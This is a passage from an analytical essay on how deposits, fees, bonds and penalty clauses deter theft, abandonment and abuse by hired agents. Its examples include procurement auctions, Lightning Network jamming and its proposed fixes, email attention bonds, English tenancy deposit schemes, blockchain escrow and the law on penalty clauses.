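So far we have assumed that the client meets a poor agent by chance. Hiring the lowest bidder makes this more likely. In the running example, an honest agent cannot accept less than $60, the cost of the work. An agent with $300 that plans to steal could offer to work for nothing and still make $790 on average.

Poor bidders have an advantage even when nobody is dishonest. *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts* (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2003) models firms that bid for a construction project before they know exactly what it will cost. All firms have the same costs but differ in wealth, which the client cannot observe. The lowest bidder wins, and the client pays it the second-lowest bid. Under this rule, each firm does best by bidding the lowest price it would accept.

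Suppose firms are bidding on a construction project that will cost $80,000 or $120,000, with equal probability. A firm that can absorb a $20,000 loss bids $100,000, the average cost. A firm with only $5,000 bids $85,000. If costs are low it makes $5,000, and if they are high it goes bankrupt and loses its $5,000. A firm with nothing bids $80,000, since it cannot lose anything. The poorest firm therefore wins, although it is no better at building.

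The low price does not save the client money. If two penniless firms bid, the client pays $80,000 when costs turn out low. When costs are high, the winner goes bankrupt and the client has to pay the full $120,000 to get the project built, plus the cost of delays, lawsuits and a new tender. On average, the client pays $100,000 plus half the cost of a bankruptcy.

Inviting more bidders makes this problem worse by raising the chance that a weak firm wins. If a fifth of all firms are too weak to absorb the loss, a weak firm wins 36% of auctions with two bidders and 89% of auctions with ten. But Calveras and colleagues point out that real firms also differ in their costs, so more bidders may bring in a more efficient builder.

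The problem exists outside the model too. More than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects with liabilities of over $21 billion, though it is unclear from these figures how many had bid too low because they had little to lose. A closer match is the American government's 1996 auction of radio frequencies for about $10 billion. The government let the winners pay later and did not check their credit properly, and many of them went bankrupt.

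Some European countries tried to exclude bids that were far below the average. Calveras and colleagues doubt that this works, because a weak firm can raise its bid just enough to look healthy. They prefer surety bonds. The surety examines each bidder's accounts and charges weak firms more, which takes away their advantage. With the numbers above, a $40,000 bond is enough to make all firms bid the same amount and ensure that somebody always finishes the project. American public clients usually require a bond for the whole contract price, which may be more than they need. The right size depends on how uncertain the costs are, so an ordinary local road needs a smaller bond than a tunnel under the English Channel.

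A deposit works less well here, because it takes money from a firm that may need it to finish the job. Calveras and colleagues show this for letters of credit, for which a bank makes the contractor set aside specific assets. If the client demands a $40,000 letter of credit, firms with less than $40,000 cannot bid. A firm with $50,000 can bid, but it has only $10,000 left to cover a possible loss of $20,000, so it might now go bankrupt when it was safe before. Likewise, a deposit large enough to prevent theft can cause an agent to abandon the job. An agent with $1,930 that posts a $1,900 deposit has only $30 left for a job that costs $60 to finish.

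Stricter rules can also backfire in an auction. *Procurement and Accidents* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2014) considers projects that could injure outsiders, where the winner is liable if it doesn't meet a required level of safety. To put one of the paper's examples into dollars, suppose a wealthy firm can do the work for $500,000 and has to spend $100,000 on safety, so it bids $600,000. A penniless firm that plans to ignore the safety rules needs $601,000 for the work alone, so it bids that amount and loses.

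If the government raises the standard so that compliance costs $102,000, the wealthy firm has to bid $602,000 and the penniless firm wins, even though its costs are higher. All the penniless firm can lose in an accident is its $1,000 profit, so it spends almost nothing on safety. Ganuza and Gomez call this the "liability curse". They suggest surety bonds, asset requirements and less reliance on price. If all firms have the same costs, even a lottery gives a better result than an auction, because it doesn't favor the firm with the least to lose.

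## What can a small fee on every action prevent?

A fee that the agent pays whether or not it steals does not discourage theft. In the running example, $25 in fees would cut an honest agent's earnings from $40 to $15. A thief that finishes the job as cover would earn $965 instead of $990, so stealing would still bring in $950 more than honest work.

A large fee makes matters worse. If the fee is above $40, no honest agent accepts the job, but a thief would pay almost $1,000 for it. Charging for each step also favors the thief. If the job takes 50 steps at 50 cents each, an agent that finishes pays $25, while one that takes the money on the first step and disappears pays 50 cents.

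Fees on the remaining steps give an agent more reason to abandon a task, because it can avoid them by leaving. A fee paid on acceptance, like the $20 fee earlier, has no such effect. Fifty remaining steps at 50 cents each cut the gain from finishing from $40 to $15. If a rival client offers a job worth $70 after costs, the gain from switching rises from $30 to $55, and so does the deposit needed to keep the agent.

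The client could make up for this by adding $25 to the payment on completion. An agent that finishes would then get its fees back, and one that leaves midway would lose what it had paid so far. This would turn the fees into a deposit that the agent pays in installments.

### Making it expensive to block others

Fees are more useful against agents that accept tasks in bulk. Suppose a competitor of the clients accepts 10,000 jobs only to keep other agents from taking them. At 50 cents per acceptance, the competitor would pay $5,000, while an honest agent pays 50 cents out of a $40 surplus.

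A deposit can be a much stronger deterrent. If clients confiscated a $30 deposit for every abandoned job, the competitor would lose $300,000. But clients would have to decide which agents had a good reason to withdraw, which a fee doesn't require because everybody pays it. If clients instead refunded anyone who withdrew within a day, a competitor that could raise the $300,000 could block all 10,000 jobs for a day for about $82 in interest.

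A fee on acceptance has a weakness: it is the same however long an agent holds a job. A competitor that holds each job for a week instead of an hour can block the same number of hours of work with 60 acceptances instead of 10,000, which reduces its bill from $5,000 to $30.

### Jamming on the Lightning Network

Developers of the Lightning Network, a system for making small Bitcoin payments quickly, have known about this problem since 2015. Two participants lock bitcoins into a shared account, called a channel, and can then pay each other without recording every payment on the blockchain. People who don't share a channel can pay each other through a chain of intermediaries. Each intermediary's computer, or node, sets aside some of the intermediary's money until the payment completes or fails. The intermediaries earn a small fee if it completes, but only get their money back if it fails.

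An attacker can therefore send a payment to itself through other people's channels and leave it pending, which developers call jamming. According to *Channel jamming attacks*, a page from the Bitcoin developer newsletter Bitcoin Optech, one bitcoin sent through 20 channels ties up 20 bitcoins belonging to others. Each channel can hold only 483 pending payments, so the attacker can also fill all 20 by sending 483 tiny payments through them. A few hours later it cancels the payments and gets all its money back.

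The attacker might be an intermediary that wants a rival's traffic, or a merchant that wants to stop a competitor from taking payments. Riard and Naumenko, two Bitcoin developers who wrote an online guide to jamming, estimate that blocking a node with up to six channels costs 156 sats (hundred-millionths of a bitcoin) in transaction fees and 200 sats a month in forgone interest. At $100,000 per bitcoin, that is 36 cents for the first month. In their model, an attacker could make the whole network almost unusable by jamming a well-chosen 20% of its channels, which would cost between $550 and $3,300 for the first month at the same exchange rate. They assume the lowest possible transaction fees, so a real attack could cost more, but hardly enough to put off a determined attacker.

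Penalties are hard to apply after the fact here. To protect privacy, Lightning shows each node only its immediate neighbors on the path, so an intermediary cannot tell who sent a stuck payment or who is holding it up. Honest payments also fail fairly often, and a failed payment looks much the same whether or not the sender meant it to succeed.

Law (2025), in *Fee-Based Spam Prevention For Lightning*, distinguishes three charges. The sender pays an upfront fee for each node the payment reaches, even if the payment later fails. A node that delays a payment beyond a grace period pays a hold fee to the nodes waiting for it. A success fee goes to the nodes that help deliver a completed payment, and is the only one of the three that Lightning has now. The upfront fee is a per-action fee, while the hold fee depends on conduct.

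### Why 2% is enough for quick jams and useless against slow ones

Clara Shikhelman and Sergei Tikhomirov simulated upfront fees in *Unjamming Lightning* (2022). They separate quick jams, which an attacker cancels and resends every few seconds, from slow jams, which the attacker holds for hours or days. An upfront fee of 2% of the success fee fully replaced the income a node lost to quick jams. At that rate, a node that charges 100 for a completed payment would also charge 2 for every attempt.

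A small fee is enough because the attacker has to pay it so often. *Hybrid Jamming Mitigation* (Kirk-Cohen and Shikhelman, 2024) gives a formula for this. To keep 242 places in a channel occupied for two weeks with payments that each last 90 seconds, an attacker must send about 3.25 million payments. With a success fee of 1 sat and an upfront fee of 1%, this costs about 32,500 sats. At the same rate, holding 242 payments for the full two weeks would cost 2.4 sats.

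Raising the fee until it deters slow jams would drive away honest users. In an example Kirk-Cohen gave to Bitcoin Optech (2025), a payment that takes one second is charged a hundredth of a cent. At that rate, a payment that stays open for two weeks, about the longest Lightning allows, would cost $120. Since a node cannot know in advance which payments will get stuck, it would have to charge everyone the $120.

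Matt Corallo, another developer, objected that upfront payments "kinda kill the lightning UX" (user experience) because people would pay for attempts that fail. Shikhelman (2022) disagreed, and the added cost is indeed small. If half of all attempts fail, a user needs two on average, so an upfront fee of 2% of the success fee adds up to 4%. With a failure rate of 20%, it adds up to 2.5%. People may still dislike paying for failed attempts, however small the amount.

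The 2% figure depends on assumptions about honest traffic. A fee at that level compensates the victim but may be too low to stop the attack. Shikhelman and Tikhomirov chose to aim for compensation because a prohibitive fee might burden honest users too much. A merchant that gains more from a competitor's lost sales than the intermediaries lose in fees would pay the 2% and continue the attack.

### Charging for time

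A fee that rose with the time a payment was held would cover both kinds of attack. *A Hybrid Approach to Mitigating Jamming*, a summary of the combined scheme of fees and reputation, calls this the ideal but considers it unachievable on a network where nobody trusts anyone else. Neighboring nodes have no common clock, and neither can prove that it sent a message the other denies receiving, so a node that delayed a payment could blame its neighbor.

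Law's solution is to make both neighbors put money into a pot that they lose unless they agree on how to divide it, so the deposit needs no evaluator. The node that might cause a delay stakes the largest hold fee it could owe, and both nodes add matching funds. If they can't agree, the money stays locked for 20 years, after which anyone can claim it. A malicious node can still destroy the pot, but it loses money too, at least a third as much as its neighbor if the matching funds equal half the stake. Two honest nodes whose records disagree also lose their money.

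A reply to Law's post described how an attacker could profit from the hold fee. The attacker would control the nodes on both sides of an honest one, and the node on the far side would ignore a payment that the honest node offered it. The honest node cannot safely cancel the payment without closing the channel, and it owes hold fees to the attacker's other node until the blockchain confirms the closure. Law proposed an extra step in which the far node must commit to the pot before it can receive the payment, so that the honest node can back out in time if the far node doesn't respond.

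Riard (2026), in *Conditional message transfer contract to solve jamming*, suggests using the blockchain as a clock, since the Bitcoin network adds a block roughly every ten minutes. Two neighbors would sign a contract that lets them prove later whether one had passed on a particular message before a given block, and the fee would increase with the delay. According to Bitcoin Optech (2026), a node that fails to deliver the message loses the fee to its neighbor. If the neighbor is offline and can't confirm delivery, the node can recover its money minus a penalty.

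Ten-minute steps are too coarse for payments that normally take seconds, but they can distinguish an hour from two weeks. The contract is also complicated because it must handle nodes that disconnect and reconnect. Mark Erhardt, discussing it for Bitcoin Optech in August 2026, worried that the added complexity might not be worthwhile and had seen little interest from other Lightning developers.

### Reputation and stakes

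Shikhelman and Tikhomirov use reputation to deal with slow jams. Each node keeps its own record of how its neighbors have behaved. Neighbors that have brought in good fees and resolved payments quickly can use the whole channel. The rest can use only part of it, about half in the version now under development. An unknown attacker can fill that part but cannot shut out neighbors with a good record. Nodes do not share their records, since a common blacklist would give too much power to whoever ran it.

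A neighbor has to build a good record by paying fees. Before a node sends a payment to a neighbor using protected capacity, it takes the fees it has earned through that neighbor over the past six months and subtracts what it would lose if the neighbor held all its pending payments until they expired. The result must be at least as large as what the node has earned in the past two weeks from the channel on which the payment arrived, because the neighbor could block that channel. The neighbor has therefore paid enough in fees to cover this damage before it is able to do it.

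This resembles a nonrefundable deposit. An honest node builds its record through payments it would send anyway, while an attacker has to generate traffic specifically for that purpose. In the 2024 tests on a 50-node network, 94% of the slow-jamming attacker's fees went toward building a reputation, and 6% were upfront fees.

The same tests also exposed a serious flaw in the scheme, which judged the neighbor a payment came from, although the neighbor it goes to is the one that can hold it up. An attacker opened ten free channels to large nodes and one to its target. These channels attracted payments that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and the attacker held each one for five hours. The target's neighbors lost their good standing because of delays they had not caused, and the target's revenue fell to 15% of its normal level. The attacker paid little beyond the cost of opening the 11 channels.

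After the developers reversed this, Kirk-Cohen repeated the attack in *Outgoing Reputation* (2025) and found that the target's revenue rose by 84%. To fill a channel's slots with slow jams, an attacker now had to spend nearly 300 times the target's normal revenue on building a reputation. However, an attacker that blocks a whole chain of nodes still compensates only the last one.

If reputation is attached to a cryptographic key, which anyone can create for free, a node with a bad record can always start again under a new name. *Subjective Grand Conclusion*, the last chapter of Riard and Naumenko's guide, therefore considers attaching reputation to "stake certificates", which prove that a participant owns bitcoins.

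Bashiri and Khabbazian made a related proposal in 2024 for the short messages that Lightning nodes forward alongside payments, for example to request an invoice. A node would accept messages from each neighbor in proportion to the money in that neighbor's public channels, so an attacker would need a significant share of all the money on the network to do much harm. Cestari (2026), in *Onion Message Jamming in the Lightning Network*, objects that this favors large nodes and shuts out those that keep their channels private. An attacker could also open large channels to raise its limit, and would lose only the use of the money while it was in them. Because nobody can confiscate that money after an attack, the stake is more like Shavell's minimum asset requirement than a deposit.

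### When the collector profits from failure

Upfront fees can also give the nodes that collect them an incentive to make payments fail. An intermediary receives the fee whether or not the payment succeeds. It gains nothing from a single failure, but the sender will probably try again and pay again. A node that rejects payments immediately can also collect fees on far more of them than it could complete, without tying up any of its own money.

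If the success fee is 100 and the upfront fee is 50, the node earns 150 from either completing one payment or failing three. With an upfront fee of 1, it would have to fail 101 payments to earn as much as it gets from completing one.

Cestari describes a rule that Kirk-Cohen first proposed to limit this temptation. Each node would announce its upfront fee as a percentage of its success fee, with 1% suggested and 10% the maximum. At the maximum, a node earns as much from 11 failed payments as from one successful payment. A node that has run out of money on one side of its channel still has reason to collect fees on failures, since it can't complete the payments anyway. However, it risks losing future traffic, because much of the software that chooses paths avoids nodes where payments have failed before.

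The case for 1% rests on simulations that are probably better evidence about attackers' costs than about this temptation. A developer explained in a reply to Cestari's post that their simulator did not charge upfront fees, and that they had calculated 1% of total fees afterwards. That calculation can show how much an attacker would have paid, but not whether the fees would lead intermediaries to reject payments or honest users to send fewer.

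The same conflict of interest can arise whenever the party that collects a fee also influences the outcome. In the running example, a client that kept a $20 acceptance fee could make money by advertising jobs that didn't exist. A platform that charges freelancers to bid earns money from hopeless bids, and a service that charges AI agents per request may earn money from failed requests. Paying the fee to someone with no influence over the outcome removes this incentive, but then the fee no longer compensates the party whose time or money was tied up.

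### What Lightning has adopted so far

Jamming was still free in August 2026. The network had not introduced upfront fees, though Erhardt thought developers were still pursuing them. The reputation scheme was further along. It uses a signal to warn the next node that a payment is using protected capacity and that the node's reputation will suffer if it causes a delay. By October 2025, LND, one of the main Lightning programs, passed this signal on without acting on it. Another, Eclair, could also set the signal, and Kirk-Cohen was adding it to a third, LDK.

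The slow progress is weak evidence about whether a 2% fee would work, because several independent teams have to agree on any change and build it into their software. According to the *Jamming Mitigation Call Summary* from January 2023, developers were already asking whether to start with something simple, such as a capped fee of 1 sat per hop, and learn from experience.

Collecting a tiny fee on each message would also slow everyone's messages, even when there is no attack. Cestari calculates that two neighbors would have to exchange one and a half round trips of data at each hop, up from half a round trip today. Developers who replied preferred to begin with a free mechanism in which nodes tell neighbors to slow down when they send too much. Cestari warned that an attacker could exploit it by making two honest nodes throttle each other. A fee would at least pay the nodes under attack.

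### A refundable deposit on each email

Spam is a similar problem, since sending a million emails costs almost nothing. But with email it's possible to charge only for unwanted messages, because someone who reads an email usually knows at once whether it was welcome. A Lightning node, by contrast, can't distinguish a quick jam from an honest failure.

*An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) proposes an "attention bond". A stranger who wants to reach someone must put up a sum of money that the recipient chooses. After reading the message, the recipient decides whether to keep the money or return it.

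Suppose every email from a stranger costs a flat 5 cents. A spammer who earns $500 from a million messages would have to pay $50,000, so he would give up. But a charity writing to 1,000 people who would be glad to hear from it would also have to pay $50, and might decide not to write. A fraudster who expects to make $1 per message would still pay the 5 cents. With a 5-cent bond instead, the spammer would still give up, but the charity would get its money back. Recipients worried about fraud could demand a $2 bond, which would stop the fraudster too.

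Loder and colleagues argue that a tax can block messages worth sending and let harmful ones through. A bond makes use of the sender's knowledge of what is in the message before the recipient has spent any time on it. Someone who expects to lose the bond will not write unless the message is worth that much to him.

The recipient judges the message and also gets the money, so they can gain by keeping the bond even when they welcomed the message. If recipients keep every bond on unwelcome messages and one in ten on welcome ones, a 50-cent bond costs unwelcome senders 50 cents per message and welcome senders an average of 5 cents. If recipients keep every bond, it becomes a flat charge of 50 cents. A recipient who hopes to hear from the same people again has a reason to return the money, but one who doesn't loses nothing by keeping it.

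## Who holds the deposit, and who decides that the agent failed?

A client that holds a $1,900 deposit and also decides whether the agent has stolen anything has much more to gain by cheating than the recipient of an email, who can wrongly keep a few cents. The client could let the agent finish the job, declare a theft, keep the deposit and withhold the $100 payment. That would leave it $2,000 better off, whereas a dishonest agent could have stolen only $1,000. Even an honest agent will refuse to post the deposit if it expects this.

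### Why employers rarely take deposits from workers

In their model, Dickens and colleagues find that employers should take a large deposit from new workers. They consider four explanations for why so few employers take any deposit: workers lack the cash, workers don't trust the employer with it, courts refuse to enforce penalties, and deposits damage morale.

Workers' lack of cash can't fully explain why upfront payments of any size are rare. Most workers have some savings, so if cash were the only obstacle, firms would at least take what workers could give, or pay new workers nothing at first.

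Distrust is a better explanation, since a firm that holds a deposit gains by claiming that the worker shirked. But Dickens and colleagues doubt that distrust matters much for the typical employer. If it did, large firms with a reputation to protect could take bigger deposits than small ones and pay lower wages, but they pay higher wages. This test is fairly weak, because large firms may pay more for other reasons, such as the difficulty of supervising a big workforce. We also can't learn much from it about a client that hires a stranger once and has no reputation to lose.

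They take the law more seriously. A court would probably treat the confiscation of a large deposit as a penalty and refuse to allow it, but courts let a firm dismiss a shirker even if he loses seniority pay worth more than the damage he did. They are puzzled that few employers and workers fight over this limit in court, since more would if it often mattered. The reason may only be that firms don't write clauses they expect a court to reject.

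Dickens and colleagues find morale the most important explanation. Managers hesitate to impose a punishment that looks far worse than the offense, and workers who never shirk may resent the threat. Dickens and colleagues argue that a threat can make people refuse what they would have done willingly on request. Their evidence is mostly personnel textbooks, everyday observation and surveys about fairness, so their case rests partly on the weakness of the other explanations. It also concerns long relationships, in which employers depend on goodwill, and a client that hires a contractor for a week has less goodwill to lose.

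### Why giving the money to charity isn't enough

An obvious remedy for the holder's temptation is to never give the client a forfeited deposit. Baseball teams, for example, fine their players but give the money to charity.

Dickens and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because an employer can still threaten to give a worker's deposit to the Red Cross unless he works harder or accepts lower pay. They ask whether readers would trust them with $10,000 that they could only give away, and expect most would not if the four of them were in a position to ask for a favor.

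In the running example, the client could demand a second, unpaid job that takes $60 worth of the agent's time. The agent would rather do the work than lose $1,900. To prevent this, someone other than the client has to hold the deposit and decide whether the agent forfeits it.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Even an evaluator with nothing to gain will sometimes blame an honest agent. In the running example, if this happens in 2% of honest jobs, the agent loses an average of $38 of its $1,900 deposit and $2 of its payment per job, which eliminates its $40 surplus.

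As we saw, the usual reply is to punish only clear cases and require a larger deposit. Dickens and colleagues cite work by Nalebuff and Scharfstein and by Bolton, which shows that the test doesn't have to be perfect. Even if workers dislike risk, a firm needs to do almost no monitoring if its test is accurate and it can impose large penalties.

To see how this works, let p be the chance that the evaluator finds a real theft, e the chance that it wrongly finds one, G the thief's gain and T the total at stake, meaning the deposit plus the payment. Stealing raises the chance of losing T from e to p, so deterrence requires (p − e)T ≥ G. An honest agent's expected loss from mistakes is then at least

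eT = eG/(p − e).

This depends only on G and the ratio of e to p. With p at 50% and e at 2%, the expected loss from mistakes is about $42. Suppose a stricter standard of proof halves p to 25% but cuts e to 0.1%. The deposit then has to rise to about $3,916, which costs $7.53 a week to lock up, but the expected loss falls to $4. The honest agent now keeps about $28 of its $40 and accepts the job.

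The reply works in theory, but it requires a deposit of nearly four times what the agent could steal. The agent may not have the money, and a court may not let the client keep the deposit. The client must also stick to the strict standard once it holds the deposit, and Bolton's work suggests that the client may not. A client that repeats the same inspection 20 times, with independent errors, raises the chance of a false finding back to 2%.

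Dickens and colleagues cite workers' strong objections to computer monitoring as evidence that mistakes matter little in practice, because the monitoring was more accurate and should have protected the innocent. But workers may have objected to the loss of privacy, or doubted that the computers were accurate.

If a deposit deters everyone who would have stolen, every forfeiture that still occurs is a mistake, which makes it hard to judge such a system by its results.

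### Who has the money during a dispute

If an agent can pay the full penalty, mistaken verdicts cost it the same on average whether it pays before the job or after the verdict. A 2% chance of wrongly losing $1,900 is an expected loss of $38. An agent with only $300 of reachable assets would lose just $6 on average, but only because the penalty can take no more than $300 and so hardly threatens it.

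A deposit and a penalty charged afterwards differ in who has to sue when the parties disagree. Suppose going to court costs $200, which the winner can't recover. A client that holds a deposit can keep up to $200 of it without a reason, because the agent would spend at least that much to recover it. With a penalty charged afterwards, the agent still has the money and the client has to sue, so the client drops any claim below $200, including a justified $30 penalty for abandonment. Whoever holds the money gains an advantage roughly equal to the cost of going to court. Compared with a deposit, a later penalty therefore gives honest agents more protection against invented claims but gives clients less protection against real breaches.

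Even an agent that wins a dispute also loses money by waiting. If the dispute ties up a $1,900 deposit for 59 days, the agent loses about $31 in interest at 10% a year, and if it has only enough money for one deposit, it can't take other work in the meantime. So it may well accept an unfair deduction to get the rest back quickly.

### Neutral custody

Rented housing shows what happens when a neutral party holds the deposit or settles the dispute. In England between 2000 and 2003, former tenants said that landlords had unreasonably withheld the deposit in 21% of completed tenancies that involved one, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament. The government had not asked the landlords for their view.

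Since April 2007, landlords in England and Wales have had to protect deposits through an approved scheme. *Tenancy deposit protection schemes*, from the housing charity Shelter, explains that in a custodial scheme the landlord pays the money into the scheme's account, where it stays until the tenancy ends. In an insured scheme, the landlord keeps the deposit and the scheme insures it. If the tenant disputes a deduction, the landlord has to hand the money over until the dispute is settled, according to the payments company PayProp (2026). Both kinds of scheme offer free adjudication.

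Bastin (2025), in *What 2025 taught us about deposit disputes*, gives figures from the Tenancy Deposit Scheme, where Bastin heads dispute resolution. The schemes protect 4.7 million deposits, worth £1,175 on average, and 54% are in custodial schemes. Adjudicators decided 46,950 cases in the year to March 2025, or 1% of all deposits. Most of the 4.7 million tenancies didn't end that year, so this figure doesn't support Bastin's conclusion that 99% of tenancies ended without a dispute. Landlords registered 1.56 million deposits in 2021–22, which is a better guide to annual turnover. On that basis, adjudicators decided disputes in about 3% of the tenancies that ended.

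There may also be few disputes because tenants give up. The campaign group Generation Rent's *Flaws in deposit protection cost 1 in 5 private renters hundreds* reports a survey of 2,000 private renters, of whom 22% had faced deductions they considered unfair but only 4% had used the formal process. Almost half didn't know they could. Among those who let an unfair deduction stand, 26% said the landlord had threatened to claim more if they complained, had refused adjudication or had never protected the deposit. A landlord who can't decide the outcome can still make a dispute look risky by threatening a larger claim, which is very close to what Dickens and colleagues predicted.

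Of the tenants who challenged a deduction through the Tenancy Deposit Scheme, 77% got back some of the disputed money and 32% got all of it. Tenants who challenge a deduction probably have stronger cases than those who give up.

The 21% of tenancies before 2007 and the 22% of renters today come from surveys that asked different people different questions, and landlords still hold nearly half of all deposits. The similar figures therefore don't show that neutral custody achieved nothing. Comparing complaints under custodial and insured schemes would be more useful.

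In June 2026 the housing minister, Matthew Pennycook, defended the government's plan to abolish insured schemes, in which landlords hold the money. He cited an "inherent power imbalance" in that arrangement and growing evidence of fraud, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Tenancy Deposit Schemes* (2026). Property118's *Government hints insured deposit schemes may be axed over fraud concerns* (2026) quotes another answer, in which he said, based on reports from tenant groups, that tenants in insured schemes can feel pressured to accept deductions. Insured disputes are also slower, taking 59 days on average at one provider between May and July 2025, according to Landlord Today's *Vast majority of tenants get back most or all of deposits* (2025).

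A neutral holder has its own incentives. *Government plans to collect interest from tenancy deposits* (Loc, 2026) explains that custodial schemes are free because the providers keep the interest. The providers therefore earn a little more the longer they hold the money. Under draft legislation, the government would take some of that interest in England from March 2027 and spend it on programs for tenants. Abolishing insured schemes was still a proposal in late November 2026.

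The system also relies on a penalty charged afterwards to make landlords take part. A landlord who fails to protect a deposit can owe the tenant up to three times its value, according to Big Issue's *How landlords pocket money from deposits using unfair tactics* (2026). But the tenant has to go to court to collect this, and Citizens Advice has described tenants with unprotected deposits who were afraid to sue or couldn't afford to. In Generation Rent's survey, 7% of tenants said their landlord hadn't protected the deposit.

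Arbitration can work the same way for other tasks if both sides agree to it before the job starts. If a hearing costs $400 and one job in 100 leads to one, arbitration adds an average of $4 per job, about as much as locking up the $1,900 for a week. Evidence is a harder problem than cost. Cleaning is an issue in 54% of the Tenancy Deposit Scheme's disputes, and dated photographs can often settle those. An arbitrator deciding whether a bookkeeper copied a customer list has much less evidence.

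### Deposits from both sides

A client that also puts up a deposit has something to lose by lying. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) uses this idea to sell digital files without an arbitrator. A smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out money by fixed rules, holds the buyer's and seller's deposits.

The seller publishes the price and a hash of the file, a short code calculated from its contents, and pays a deposit into the contract. The buyer pays in the price and its own deposit. The seller then encrypts the file and sends it, and the buyer either accepts it or complains by submitting what it received. If the buyer complains, the contract decrypts the submission and checks it against the hash. A seller who sent the wrong file loses its deposit, and so does a buyer who complained about the right one. If the submission is unreadable,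 the contract can't determine which party is at fault, so it destroys both deposits and the payment.

Suppose the price P is $100, the file is worth V = $150 to the buyer, and the seller's deposit S and the buyer's deposit B are $80 each. The main outcomes are:

| Seller sends | Buyer's response | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right file | Accepts | P = $100 | V − P = $50 |
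| Right file | Complains falsely | P = $100 | V − P − B = −$30 |
| Right file | Submits garbage or never replies | −S = −$80 | V − P − B = −$30 |
| Wrong file | Complains | −S = −$80 | $0 |
| Wrong file | Submits garbage or never replies | −S = −$80 | −P − B = −$180 |
| Garbage | Complains | −S = −$80 | −P − B = −$180 |
| Garbage | Accepts | P = $100 | −P = −$100 |

A buyer who receives the right file does best to accept it, and a seller who expects honest responses does best to send it. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari conclude that if both deposits are above zero, honesty on both sides is the only equilibrium in which each player's choice is best at every stage.

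However, their analysis leaves out the outcome in the last row of the table, which the rules allow. A buyer who receives garbage loses $180 by complaining but only $100 by accepting it as good. A seller who foresees this can send garbage and still collect the $100. Larger deposits make the problem worse because they give the buyer more reason to accept. The scheme deters sellers from sending wrong files, which the contract can identify, much better than it deters them from sending unreadable ones.

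It also makes the strong assumptions that both sides know the price, transaction fees are negligible and nobody will pay to hurt the other side. Above all, the buyer must know the file's hash in advance. A client that commissions a new report can't know its hash, because the report doesn't exist yet. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari accept that if there is no way to verify delivery, the problem may be impossible to solve without a trusted third party.

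*Extracting functional programs from Coq, in Coq* (2021) describes a contract for selling physical goods, where the program can't check anything. The paper uses the contract as an example for verifying software and assumes that both parties follow the rules. For an item priced at $100, the buyer and seller each pay in $200. Once the buyer confirms delivery, the buyer can withdraw $100 and the seller $300. If the buyer never confirms, both lose everything they could have withdrawn.

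The buyer can therefore destroy $300 of the seller's money at a cost of $100, which puts it in a strong position to demand a discount. An opposite problem, at least as serious, is that a purely selfish buyer would confirm even after receiving nothing, because confirming returns $100 and refusing returns nothing. The seller then needn't deliver. The contract works only with buyers who are angry enough at a cheat to give up $100 to punish it, but who never use the same power against an honest seller.

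### What courts will enforce

Even if a neutral party holds the deposit and an arbitrator decides whether the agent failed, a court may still refuse to let the client keep the money. By the early 16th century, English creditors often secured a promise with a penal bond, which made the other party owe a fixed sum unless he kept the promise. The creditor didn't have to prove any loss and could demand far more than he had lost. The UK Supreme Court's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015) describes how judges and Parliament gradually limited these claims to the actual damage. Today, courts enforce a sum agreed in advance as damages but not one that is a penalty. If they strike out a penalty, the client can still sue for its actual loss.

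The judgment also set a new test, under which a clause is a penalty if the burden it puts on the party in breach is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the other side has in performance. A clause can be valid even if it sets a sum above the likely loss and is meant to deter breach, but nobody has a legitimate interest in punishment for its own sake. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2015) reports that the court upheld the disputed clauses both in this case, about the sale of an advertising group, and in a parking case that it heard alongside.

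A 1914 case shows what such an interest can be. The tire maker Dunlop tried to collect £5 for every tire, cover or tube that a dealer sold below the list price. A single discounted sale caused Dunlop no direct loss, but undercutting could have disrupted its whole sales network, and the House of Lords upheld the charge. A client might similarly argue that a deposit protects it against all thefts, including those it never discovers. This looks reasonable for a $1,900 deposit against a $1,000 theft, but hopeless for the $99,900 deposit the client would need if it detected only 1% of thefts.

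American courts generally look more closely at the loss. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American law quoted by the Court of Appeals of Washington (1989), the agreed sum must be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. Qualls (2016) finds that almost every state has a similar test, under which the harm must be hard to estimate and the sum must be a reasonable estimate of it. In California, a clause is invalid if the sum is designed to greatly exceed the damage and the clause serves mainly as a threat, according to Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses*.

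These rules conflict with deterrence, which requires a charge equal to the agent's gain divided by the probability of detection. In *Phillips v. Phillips* (1991), which Alexi's *Are liquidated damages clauses enforceable in Texas* quotes, the Texas Supreme Court rejected a clause that charged a multiple of the actual damages, calling it a penalty on its face. If a court let the client in the running example keep only $1,000 of the deposit, the amount the agent stole, the client would have to detect about 91% of thefts to deter an agent that finishes the job to hide the theft, and about 96% to deter one that skips the work.

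Dickens and colleagues find it somewhat mysterious that courts interfere with such agreements at all. One common justification is again the holder's temptation, since a party that stands to collect much more than it lost has a reason to provoke a breach.

The UK Supreme Court confirmed that the rule against penalties can apply to a forfeited deposit, just as it can to a sum due afterwards. Legislatures also limit some deposits directly. Most American jurisdictions cap a tenant's deposit at one or two months' rent, and England has capped it at five weeks' rent since 2019.

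Careful drafting may help with abandonment. In English law, the rule against penalties covers only sums due for breaking a contract. If an agent promises to finish and owes $30 when it doesn't, a court can ask whether the $30 is a penalty. If the contract instead lets the agent withdraw for $30, withdrawing isn't a breach and the $30 is a price. But judges look at a clause's substance, not its label, so a client can't make a $50,000 penalty enforceable by calling it a withdrawal fee.

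## What happened where deposits or fines were introduced?

When a client starts asking for deposits and gets better results, agents may be behaving better because they have something to lose (deterrence), or the worst agents may have left because they can't or won't put up the money (exclusion). The client may not care which it was, but exclusion helps only if someone better can take over the jobs.

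### Bonds for oil wells in Texas

Oil and gas producers have to plug a well when they stop using it, because an open well can pollute groundwater. Plugging a typical well costs between $22,000 and $180,000, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School, and earns the producer nothing. A firm with few assets may therefore prefer to go bankrupt and leave the state with an "orphan" well.

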